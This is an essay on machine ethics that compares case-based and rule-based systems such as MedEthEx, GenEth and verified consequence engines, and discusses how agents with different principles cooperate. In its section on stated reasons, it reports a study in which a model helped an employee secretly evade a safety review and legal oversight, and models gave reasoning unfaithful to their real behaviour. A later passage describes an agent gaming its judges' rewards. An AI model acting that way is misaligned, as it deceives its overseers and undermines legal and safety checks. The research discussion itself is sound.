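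The best reply to the charge of conformity is probably to let the experts change their minds. When the program disagrees with them, they can review the reasons on both sides before giving a final verdict. If the program's reasons reveal that they treat two similar patients differently because of age, they may decide that it was right. The panel should include people who did not judge the training cases. It should also read equally well-written arguments for both sides, since a model that has learned to argue more confidently may not judge any better.

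## What can be guaranteed, and what deduction adds

When Cointe and colleagues objected that casuistry does not guarantee an agent's ethical behaviour, they did not say what a guarantee should cover. A hospital that wants a program for refusals of treatment could ask for four different assurances:

1. Agreement with the training cases: the program gives the experts' verdict on every case it learned from.
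2. A probable error rate: the program is unlikely to get more than, say, 5% of similar cases wrong.
3. A proved property: whatever the input, the program never does some specified thing, such as ranking each of two actions above the other.
4. Right conduct: the program does the right thing for real patients.

Agreement with the training cases is the easiest guarantee to get and the least useful, since a program that only memorises those cases also agrees with them. A probable error rate applies to new patients, but it depends on testing the program on a random sample of them. A proof needs no sample because it covers every possible input, but it establishes only the property that someone thought to state, and it assumes that the input is correct.

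Testers can estimate an error rate for any program, and no way of building one guarantees right conduct. The methods differ in the other two assurances:

| System | Agreement with its training cases | Property proved for every input |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | Yes, if the verdicts don't clash | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour program | Yes, if the verdicts don't clash | Yes, if a case is just a few scores |
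| Language model | No, though developers can measure it | Not at present |
| Hand-written logic program | Has no training cases | Yes |

The answer is partly yes for the nearest-neighbour program, because someone can run it on every possible set of scores, as in the earlier comparison over 18 patients. Nobody can run a program on every possible description of a patient in ordinary English.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) make a similar distinction in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. If a system learns an explicit set of rules, established methods for verifying programs apply to it. For a system that learns everything from data, a proof gives only probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions, and developers may have to fall back on testing.

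### Which programs reason by proximity

The criticism that casuistic systems reason by proximity and not deduction applies to nearest-neighbour programs and neural networks, including language models, but not to Horty's models of precedent, even though Horty's models work from stored cases.

It is also false of MedEthEx and GenEth. MedEthEx applies its clauses by resolution, an automatic theorem-proving method that proves a statement by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction. In the case of the man who denies that he has cancer, the program assumes that trying again is not better than accepting his refusal. This contradicts the third clause, so trying again must be better.

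The program uses induction earlier, to generalise from four verdicts to a rule, and deduction cannot correct a mistake from that stage. For example, if someone mislabels the religious patient's case, the program can validly deduce seven wrong verdicts.

Cointe and colleagues were therefore wrong about how these programs reach a verdict, but right that nothing guarantees the verdict is correct. The advantage of a written rule is that people can examine it before anyone relies on it.

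### Checking MedEthEx on every input

Anderson and colleagues think a good ethical theory should be consistent, so that it never makes an action both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It should also be complete, so that it gives an answer in any dilemma. They chose to express rules as logical clauses partly because a computer can check such rules for consistency.

MedEthEx has three duty differentials, each ranging from −4 to 4, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. For each combination, one can test whether the rule ranks the first action above the second and whether it also ranks the second above the first. Anderson and colleagues did not publish the result of such a test, and the count below is new.

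| Autonomy differential | Combinations | Each action ranks above the other |
|---|---|---|
| −4 or −3 | 162 | 0 |
| −2 | 81 | 23 |
| −1 | 81 | 35 |
| 0 | 81 | 35 |
| 1 | 81 | 35 |
| 2 | 81 | 23 |
| 3 or 4 | 162 | 0 |
| Total | 729 | 151 |

A reader can check the middle row by hand. When the two actions are equal on autonomy, the rule fails to rank the first above the second in 23 of the 81 combinations, and fails to rank the second above the first in 23 others. In the remaining 35 (81 − 46), it ranks each action above the other.

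Suppose a doctor is comparing two exercise programmes for a patient. They are equally safe and respect her wishes equally, but the first is better by 2 for her quality of life, so any ethicist would choose it. Comparing the first with the second gives differentials of (0, 2, 0) for harm, benefit and autonomy. The second clause requires at least −1, −3 and −1, so the first programme ranks above the second. Comparing the second with the first gives (0, −2, 0), which also satisfies the clause, so the second programme also ranks above the first.

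None of the 151 combinations is among the 18 refusals that MedEthEx is designed to handle, so the rule is inconsistent only outside its intended domain. In those 18 refusals, the two options always differ by at least 2 on autonomy, so no training case could have shown the program what to do when they are equal.

The 151 combinations vary in seriousness. In one, the two actions are identical, so a tie is correct. In 30, one action is at least as good on every duty and better on at least one, as with the exercise programmes. The other 120 are real conflicts between duties. Every combination except the identical pair is counted twice, once from each action's side.

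The same check also shows that the rule is complete, meaning that it ranks the actions in at least one direction in all 729 combinations. It also shows that the rule never ranks an action alone in first place if that action is worse on some duties and better on none. This second result follows from the rule's second clause. Two identical actions satisfy the clause because their differentials are all 0, which is above all three of its bounds. Raising a differential can never break a lower bound, so an action that is at least as good on every duty always satisfies the clause.

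### Three options instead of two

A rule can rank every pair of actions consistently and still fail to put three in order. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as able to order a whole list of actions, which requires that its rankings never form a cycle. Another new calculation shows that MedEthEx's clauses do not meet this condition.

In the nearest-neighbour comparison, the stroke patient's refusal is fully autonomous. Suppose the doctor has a third option, such as leaving the question open until the next appointment, and an ethicist scores it 0 on every duty.

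| Option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Try again | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule ranks the three options in a cycle, so whichever one the doctor chooses, another ranks above it. Accepting ranks above trying again because it is better by 3 on autonomy. Trying again ranks above leaving it open, with differentials of (2, 0, −1). Leaving it open ranks above accepting, with differentials of (2, 0, −2), which satisfy the third clause. None of these rankings holds in reverse.

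MedEthEx as published does not have this fault, because it never compares more than two options and never gives autonomy a score of 0. But GenEth's rules have the same form, and its designers use them to sort longer lists, so they should check for such circles first.

### Repairing the rule

The simplest repair is to restrict the rule to its domain. MedEthEx could answer only when the scores describe one of the 18 intended patients, and the proof of consistency would then cover every answer it gives. But nobody could use the rule for anything else. Anderson and colleagues had planned to test whether it worked in other dilemmas involving the same duties, and the 151 combinations suggest where it would go wrong.

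Designers can also require preference to run one way only, so that one action counts as better only if it ranks above the other and the other does not rank above it. This turns contradictions into ties. Anderson and Anderson already treat them that way, but a tie between the two exercise programmes is still a mistake. Designers could fix it by also requiring the system to choose an action that is at least as good on every duty and better on one. That settles 30 of the combinations. The 120 real conflicts still need a judgement. For example, if one action is better by 1 at preventing harm and the other is better by 2 for quality of life, somebody has to decide which difference matters more. Requiring one-way preference does not remove circles, because every ranking in a circle already runs one way.

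Fixed prohibitions, by contrast, remove options before the rule compares the rest. GenEth's rule for cars cannot choose between taking over and leaving the driver in control when the driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian. If the car were banned from taking over whenever that would put a person in more danger, it would leave the driver in control. The same ban would also cover a driver who scrapes a parked car to avoid a child, without an eighth training case. But a person has to write each prohibition, and sometimes every option breaks one. The designers then have to rank the prohibitions, which brings back the problem of weighing duties.

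The remaining repair is to refer unfamiliar cases to a person. Dyoub and colleagues describe a proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and others for robots that follow an ethical code and, when their automated reasoning fails, stop and ask people what to do. Contradictions and circles can trigger such a referral, because a program can detect them without having the right answer. Referral suits a program that advises a doctor better than one that drives a car, because there is no time to consult anyone before swerving. It also misses cases where the rule gives a single clear answer that is wrong, for instance because the description leaves out pressure from the patient's family.

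### The best case for logic-based ethics

In logic-based ethics, designers write the rule themselves instead of having a program learn it from judged cases. Defenders of this approach can say that the rule is open to inspection from the start, that no quirk of training cases can distort it, and that a computer can prove, as no amount of testing can, that the program follows the rule in every situation the designers describe.

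Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a program that chooses among a robot's possible actions. The robot is heading for a target when it notices a person walking toward a hole. Normally it should avoid collisions, but it may get in the person's way to prevent a fall. The program, which they call a consequence engine, works as follows:

1. It simulates each available action and records what would happen to the people and to the robot.
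2. It keeps only the actions with the least bad outcome for the people.
3. Among those, it keeps the ones with the least bad outcome for the robot.
4. The robot picks whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target.

Dennis and colleagues verified the engine with a model checker, a program that checks every possible run of another program for violations of a stated property. They gave the engine four unnamed actions. Each could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four.

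The model checker proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will end with a person in the hole only if it predicts the same of every other action. It also proved that the engine selects an action that would put the robot in the hole only if every other action would do the same or would harm a person. These are the priorities the designers intended. Similar properties can be proved of a learned rule, but here there is no question of whether a learner picked up the right priorities.

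Dennis and colleagues also put the engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, one robot and two people. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. The model checker proved that whenever the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person did not fall. Yet one of the two people fell 71.875% of the time.

The engine had no error. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its target. By the time it could detect that this person was in danger, the hole was in the way. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave the robot with no good move later. The 71.875% figure applies only to this crude grid, but it illustrates how a program can satisfy every property its designers proved and still let someone get hurt.

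### Logic needs judgement too

The proofs about the consequence engine depend on a simulator that predicts outcomes correctly and on priorities that people chose beforehand, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes a similar dependence in an agent called Ethan. A model checker verified that Ethan chooses a plan that violates a principle only if all the other options are worse. But the plans reach Ethan already labelled with the principles they affect, so a wrong label leads to a wrong choice that is still consistent with the proof.

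The premises can also be wrong in ways their writers do not notice. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that was supposed to get people out during a fire at night by turning on the lights and starting an evacuation. It used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and forbids using something bad as a means to something good. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The principle therefore forbade turning on the lights to get people to safety.

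The program then reasoned correctly to a terrible conclusion. People need the lights on to see their way out and reach safety. But the lights being on has a negative value and is a means to safety, so the principle forbids it, and the house was not evacuated.

Each line of this model looks reasonable on its own, and Dennis and Fisher expect that many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. The designers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, so that having the lights on is no longer bad in itself.

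They conclude that approval by the people affected is not enough, and distinguish checking whether the program follows its ethical theory from checking whether the theory has the right content. The second check involves testing the program in situations where people already know the answer, such as whether the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) had earlier applied this second kind of check to an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency. The aircraft could land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with overhead power lines or in a field full of people. Its principles ranked damage to property as the least serious violation and harm to people as the most serious. The model checker went through every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for instance,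 that the aircraft would use the road only if no empty field was available.

A situation with an agreed answer is a judged case. Designers of logic-based systems use such cases to test a theory rather than to learn one, but they still need people to describe the situation and agree on the verdict. Cointe and colleagues remark that logic-based systems usually take their account of what is good or bad as given. Someone has to supply that account, and the smart home example shows how one number in it can matter.

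The guarantee of a logic-based system is therefore also conditional. Its verdict is right if its principles are right and it reads the situation correctly. The same is true of MedEthEx, but its principles come from a different source, and each source has its own typical failure. A learned rule may go wrong on a case missing from its training examples, as with the swerving driver, while a hand-written rule may have consequences that nobody worked out. Much the same checks catch both kinds of mistake, so a designer should verify a learned rule as carefully as a hand-written one.

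### Whether stated reasons are an explicit ethics

Language models can also state principles. If a doctor asks one about the stroke patient, it may reply that she understands her decision and that competent adults may refuse treatment. Zhong and colleagues quote James Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent as one that can represent ethical principles and use them to analyse a situation, much as a chess program represents the board and uses that representation to work out its next move. A language model's stated principle may have had no effect on its verdict, so one that can state principles may only seem to meet this definition.

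Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this with training that closely resembles learning from judged cases. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training examples.

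The researchers then used the models' new choices to work out which weights they had learned, and separately asked the models to report those weights. For GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54. Before fine-tuning, the model's reports had a correlation of only 0.10 with the same weights, so the fine-tuned model's reports were not just guesses about what most people like. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to 0.74, measured on characters not in those examples.

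This is good evidence that a model can describe something it learned only from examples. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and even 0.74 means only about 55%. In MedEthEx, by contrast, the written rule is the rule the system uses. The experiment also used choices about shopping and similar matters, where there is less reason for a model to give the answer that sounds best.

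A model can report its values accurately even if they are bad. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which uses a similar method, defines the faithfulness of a self-report as its correlation with the model's actual preferences, whether or not the training was meant to instil them. If a model had learned to ignore autonomy and reported this, the report would be faithful and very useful to a hospital.

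One can also test a stated reason by changing the case. If the model accepts the stroke patient's refusal because she understands it, the verdict should usually change when her notes are rewritten so that she no longer understands it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of experiment in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and generates new answers to see how often the behaviour recurs.

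One model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. Experiments traced this to an instruction in the prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold", which nobody would state as a principle that justifies evading legal oversight. Karvonen and colleagues found cases in which models that reason in writing before they answer gave reasoning that did not reflect the real cause of their behaviour. Training models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour improved their predictions in new settings, but training them to explain their behaviour had mixed results.

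The evidence on moral reasons is less direct. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and sorted the models' reasons by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Reasons and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models appealed to universal principles to support choices that fitted a lower stage better. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgements of concrete cases.

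Kasat and colleagues used another language model to assign the stages, and a single choice can suit several stages, so some of the mismatches may not be real. Agreement between a model's stated reason and its choice is also weak evidence that the reason led to the choice, because the model could choose first and then produce a reason that fits. Experiments that change the facts of a case are more informative than comparisons of stated reasons with choices.

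A language model's stated principles are therefore evidence about its ethics, and sometimes good evidence, but checking them is no substitute for checking the model. A hospital could produce a rule that can be verified by asking the model to draft one from the judged cases, having ethicists correct the draft, and using a logic program to apply it. The checks on MedEthEx would then work on this rule too. But if the language model also read the patient's notes and assigned the scores, its mistakes in those steps could still affect the result.

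Dennis and Fisher suggest something similar for systems that learn their users' values over time. Such a system would store what it learned as explicit rules or priorities, retest these on standard situations while in use, and alert someone if the users' preferences seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics.

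## Cooperating with agents that hold other principles

The last of the four charges that Cointe and colleagues made against casuistry is that agents with different desires and principles will still find it difficult to cooperate. They had in mind programs that share resources, exchange data or act together, in fields such as transport and high-frequency trading. Put in order, their argument has four steps:

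1. An agent that depends on others has to judge their conduct, for instance to decide whom to work with and whom to punish.
2. To judge them fairly, it has to take account of their ethics as well as its own.
3. It can understand their ethics only if it represents its own explicitly.
4. A casuistic agent knows only which cases resemble which, so it has no ethics that it could state or compare with another agent's.

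The first step holds for some kinds of cooperation but not all. Two delivery robots that always give way to the right can share a corridor without judging each other. An agent needs to judge another when it relies on that agent's discretion. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a trading program that follows principles of responsible investment but cannot tell whether other traders follow them too. The other steps need more examination, and the model Cointe and colleagues built in 2016 is the best place to start.

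### The 2016 model

The model separates a theory of the good from a theory of the right. The theory of the good determines which actions are moral, using values such as generosity and moral rules such as "lying is wrong". The theory of the right determines what to do when morality, desires and practical limits conflict. A starving orphan who steals an apple acts immorally under most theories of the good, but many philosophers would still find the theft acceptable.

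An agent makes a decision in four stages:

1. It forms beliefs about the situation, and desires.
2. It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It applies its values and moral rules to find out which actions are moral.
4. It checks the actions against a ranked list of ethical principles. It prefers the action that satisfies the highest-ranked principle, and uses the lower ones to break ties.

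Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with an old objection to Kant. A man is hiding in someone's house, and a pursuer who wants to kill him asks the owner where the man is, threatening to kill the owner too if he doesn't cooperate. The owner's moral rules are to prevent murder and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble.

| Action | Do what some moral rule or desire favours | Avoid what any moral rule forbids | Double effect |
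|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The owner ranks double effect first and avoiding forbidden actions second, so he refuses to answer. Without the tie-break, telling the truth would be just as right as refusing. Many people would object to an ethics that comes so close to letting him hand over the fugitive, and because its principles are written down, they can see which one to object to.

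### Robin Hood and Little John

An agent can use the same process to judge someone else's action. In a blind judgement, the judge knows only what the other agent did and uses its own beliefs and ethics. In a partly informed judgement, it also knows the other agent's view of the situation, theory of the good or theory of the right. For example, a patient can judge whether a doctor has followed the medical code, even though the code does not bind patients. In a fully informed judgement, the judge knows everything that went into the other agent's decision and can repeat the whole process.

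Cointe and colleagues programmed an agent called Robin Hood, who can give, steal, tax, court someone or wait. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and he considers giving to the poor moral. His highest principle is to choose an action that is possible, moral and desired, but no action qualifies because he has no particular desire to give. His second principle is to choose an action that is possible, moral and not unwanted. He believes that Paul is the only poor person around, so the right action is to give to Paul.

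Little John gives to Peter instead. Robin first judges the gift blind, using only his own beliefs, and finds it unethical because he believes Peter is rich. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin judges again using Little John's beliefs, he finds the gift ethical.

The example shows that blind judgement can be unfair, but it supports the second step of the argument less than it seems to. Robin and Little John disagreed about who was poor, and Robin changed his verdict after learning one fact about what Little John believed. He did not need to know Little John's values or principles, and a casuistic agent could report such a belief just as easily.

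More information doesn't always lead to a better judgement. Little John may have been careless about checking whether Peter was poor, or he may be lying about what he believed. Cointe and colleagues leave open how agents would get such information. A fully informed judgement tests only whether an agent follows its own ethics, so Prince John could tax the poor and still pass if that was moral under his own rules.

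### Trust built from observed conduct

Agents often cannot or will not explain themselves, so Boissier and colleagues, a team that included all three authors of the 2016 paper, developed a way to judge partners by what they do. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020), in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, published a version of the same model. The judge checks each action it observes against its own ethics and calculates a score:

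score = total weight of the actions that conform / total weight of all observed actions

The weights can depend on how recent an action was or how serious its consequences were. The judge then turns the score into an image of the other agent, such as "improper", "neutral" or "congruent", and trusts the agent if the image is good enough. The judge's moral rules can also depend on trust, as in a rule against delegating work to agents known for unethical conduct. An agent can also be more or less ethical in how it forms its images. A tolerant agent sets a low standard until it has seen enough of a newcomer's behaviour, and a forgiving one gives recent actions more weight than old ones.

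Boissier and colleagues tried this in a simulated financial market. Some traders placed orders at random to create activity. Others, the ethical traders, bought when prices rose and sold when they fell, except after extreme movements, and checked each order against their ethics. Their moral rules concerned the environment. Trading shares in a company with a recognised forestry label was moral, for example, while nuclear power counted both for and against a company. The ethical traders formed three groups, each with a different theory of the good, and one trader judged all the others.

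Traders with the same ethics kept similar scores, and most of the rest slowly settled at a level that reflected their conduct. But traders that had to deal in particular assets stayed at exactly 0 or 1, because the judge considered either none of their possible actions moral or none immoral. A program with no ethics could therefore get a perfect score just because of the shares it had to trade. The results consist only of the scores, so they do not show whether agents that chose partners in this way worked together any better.

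The 18 refusals of treatment show another weakness. In the market, every action had the same weight, and a score of 0.6 or more counted as congruent. Suppose a program using MedEthEx's rule scores a second program that accepts every refusal, and the 18 cases come up equally often. The second program gives the right verdict in 11 of them, so its score of 0.61 would count as congruent even though it lets every confused patient go without life-saving treatment. Weighting the cases by the harm at stake would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

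Boissier and colleagues point out that a score of how often another agent complies with one's own rules doesn't explain why the two agents differ. Little John thinks it is immoral to steal from the poor, and Friar Tuck thinks it is immoral to steal from anyone. If Little John only counts how often Friar Tuck complies with Little John's rule, the friar gets a perfect score, and Little John never finds out that the friar's rule is broader. Little John may then invite him to help rob a rich man.

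### Two programs and 18 patients

Suppose two hospitals share a night service for patients who refuse treatment. One uses MedEthEx's rule. The other uses a program that accepts only fully autonomous refusals and tries again with everyone else. The results differ only for the two patients who have little or nothing at stake but whose refusals are not fully autonomous. MedEthEx's rule accepts those refusals.

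How much the hospitals learn about this depends on what they exchange. If they compare verdicts on MedEthEx's four training cases, they find one of the two disagreements, the man who believed false rumours about a drug. If they exchange rules, they can work out both at once. They could also exchange nothing and watch each other's decisions. If all 18 cases are equally common, the chance that n patients pass without a disagreement is

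(16/18)ⁿ

This falls below 5% only after 26 patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing both disagreements, they would need 65.

So far this favours Cointe and colleagues, since a stated rule reveals more than a few verdicts do. But two agents can state the same rule and interpret its terms differently. Suppose both hospitals used MedEthEx's rule, but only one counted a refusal on religious grounds as fully autonomous. Comparing their rules would not reveal this difference, but comparing their verdicts on the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons would. The 2016 model avoids this problem by assuming that all agents share one vocabulary of values and moral labels, which is a large assumption for programs from different makers.

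The fourth step of the argument fails for simple programs that reason by similarity. A nearest-neighbour program can send its partner its four stored cases and its distance formula. The partner can then reproduce every verdict, much as in a fully informed judgement. If the formula uses equal weights, the partner would find that the program agrees with MedEthEx on 13 of the 18 patients, and could list the other five. It would not get a reason for any of the five disagreements, but it could compare the two systems exactly. Cointe and colleagues left a measure of the similarity between two explicit ethics to future work.

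The step is more convincing for neural networks, because nobody can read a language model's ethics from its parameters, and there are too many possible patients to list all its verdicts. The objection does not apply to MedEthEx and GenEth, because the rules they learn are explicit.

### Judges that train learners

Explicit rules can also help if only some of the agents have them. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, used simplified versions of the 2016 judges to train other agents in a simulated electricity grid. Each learning agent manages the energy of a household, office or school. It decides how much to consume, store, give away, buy and sell. Four judges assess its actions, each from the standpoint of one value:

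- security of supply: an action that improves the occupants' comfort is moral
- affordability: an action that costs too much for their budget is immoral
- inclusiveness: an action that makes comfort more equal between buildings is moral
- environmental sustainability: an action that limits exchanges with the national grid is moral.

These values conflict whenever energy is short. A household that uses what it needs leaves less for others, one that cuts back loses comfort, and one that buys from the national grid acts less sustainably and may exceed its budget.

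Each judge labels every part of an action moral, immoral or neutral. The judge's score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels, or 0.5 if all are neutral. The learner's reward is the average of the judges' scores. In an example from *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (Chaput, 2022), one judge labels one part of an action moral and the other two neutral, so its score is 1. A second judge labels one part moral and two immoral, so its score is 1/3. The reward is therefore 2/3.

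*Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison de juges et d’apprenants*, a French account of the same approach, explains that the learners keep a table of numbers estimating how good each kind of action is in each kind of situation. They store none of the judges' rules, but they still learned to comply with the judges, and Chaput and colleagues found that they adapted when the rules changed. An agent can therefore fit in with several explicit ethics without having one of its own, which counts against the third step of the argument.

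But the judges controlled the learners' rewards, whereas a hospital can't retrain its neighbour's program when they disagree. The learners also never had to judge one another. Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee moral compliance. The judges see the same information as the learners. Giving the judges more would make their judgements more accurate but would reduce the privacy of the people in the buildings.

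Averaging also hides conflicts between judges. If two judges fully approve of an action and two fully condemn it, the reward is 0.5, the same as for an action that all four consider neutral, so the learner cannot distinguish the two cases. In later work, Chaput therefore gives learners each judge's score separately, which lets them recognise dilemmas and learn how their users want to settle them. For example, a family might prioritise comfort in winter and cost in summer. Chaput tested this approach with invented users.

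An agent could also exploit judges that evaluate one action at a time, by hoarding energy in one period and earning praise for generosity when it gives the energy away in the next. Chaput suggests judges that reason with arguments, where "it hoarded energy earlier" can defeat "it gave energy away". Someone has to think of the trick before adding that counterargument, but a person is more likely to notice it by reading the sequence of arguments than by seeing only the rewards rise and fall.

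### Agreement without shared principles

People often work together without first understanding one another's principles, although the argument for explicit ethics assumes that agents need to. Toulmin's commissioners agreed on almost every question while disagreeing about why. If they had insisted on settling their principles first, they might never have discussed the cases.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such results incompletely theorised agreements. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Judges who disagree about justice can still agree on the outcome of a case and on a reason no broader than the case requires. Sunstein considers this a strength of the law because it lets people with different values accept the same decision. He also thinks that broad principles can be more dangerous than comparisons between cases. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the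 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. In Sunstein's view, Justice Holmes went wrong by reasoning from a very general idea of public welfare without testing it against more modest principles that also explained the earlier cases.

An and Du's experiment suggests how often machines with different ethical theories might agree. Claude reasoned by each of three theories in turn and chose the same option under all three in 509 of the 680 contested scenarios (75%). Because one model applied all three theories, real adherents might agree less often. Still, two agents with different theories could cooperate on a great deal before they reached a case they disagreed about.

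Agents can even disagree about what makes a team acceptable. Boissier and colleagues study groups in which each member has its own standard, as in this example with three agents:

| Agent | Order of preference | Accepts a division into teams if |
|---|---|---|
| A | With B, alone, all three, with C | It would not rather work alone or join another existing team |
| B | With C, all three, with A, alone | It is no worse off than it would be alone |
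| C | With B, all three, alone, with A | No other division is better for C without being worse for someone else |

Everyone accepts two of the divisions. Either B and C work together and A works alone, or A and B work together and C works alone. In the second, C would rather work with B, but accepts the division because changing it would make A worse off. A and B can each check a division using only their own preferences. C has to know what the others want, but not why. Some groups, however, have no division that every member accepts.

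### What agreement leaves unsettled

Agreement about past cases does not settle how to treat the next one. Caputo discusses an example from the philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat when entering a church to teach his son to do the same. The son cannot tell from this alone which parts of the performance to copy. As Sunstein puts it, everything is "similar in infinite ways to everything else", so comparing cases requires some idea of which similarities matter. He eventually conceded that analogy requires some theory.

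Caputo also describes people who agree that internet services should treat minors differently from adults, but may not agree on why. Suppose some think children are easily misled, and others think parents should decide what their children see. They will agree about most children, but they may well disagree about a 15-year-old whose parents have given permission, and their earlier agreement won't settle it.

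The same can happen in the medical cases, where much more is at stake. MedEthEx's four training verdicts don't settle what to do when a misinformed patient refuses tablets that would prevent a severe stroke but not improve her daily life, so two programs that agree on all four could still disagree about her. Hospitals that had compared only those verdicts would not discover the disagreement until such a patient arrived.

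Caputo's remedy is to use principles and cases together. People would first choose the principles they want an AI system to follow, then decide sample cases to show how they interpret those principles. Where people who chose different principles reach the same verdict, the system could build on their incompletely theorised agreement. Caputo thinks that cases make principles more predictable and that existing case repositories rely too much on experts to decide which differences matter. He has not tested the proposal and says it needs experiments. He has begun working with the researchers who developed the repositories.

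Agents with different principles could also negotiate. Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, expect that several agents will increasingly share moral responsibility for a situation, and argue that an ethics designed in advance will then not be enough. Boissier and colleagues raise similar questions about groups with an ethics of their own. For example, if Friar Tuck joins the Merry Men, he has to decide whether his rule against stealing now has an exception for them.

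### Whether prediction is enough

A partner's principles might not matter if one could predict its behaviour. A doctor who has worked with a colleague for ten years may know how she will handle almost any refusal without having discussed ethics with her. Predicting behaviour is probably enough for routine cases, and it works whether the partner is a logic program, a neural network or a person.

Prediction is least reliable when the situation is new. Li and colleagues trained two language models on different documents, then on the same chats about cheese. The models gave different answers about art and transport because of the documents they were first trained on. Someone who had seen only their answers about cheese would have had little reason to expect this, but could have predicted it if they had known which documents each model was trained on.

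Asking the partner about its principles helps only to a point. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o's reports of the preferences it had learned were only partly accurate, even after extra training. Such reports can help an agent guess where a partner might differ, but the agent still needs to watch what the partner does. Neither experiment had models work together, so the results show how well one could predict a partner but don't show how well they would cooperate.

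A stated principle is therefore most useful for choosing which cases to ask about. In the shared night service, each hospital could send the other its rule, or the best description its program can give. The hospitals would look for patients on whom the two descriptions give different verdicts, run those cases through both programs, and compare the results. They would also include some cases on which the descriptions agree, in case the hospitals use the same words differently. For the two patients with little or nothing at stake, they might let the treating hospital decide, which wouldn't require either hospital to change its ethics.
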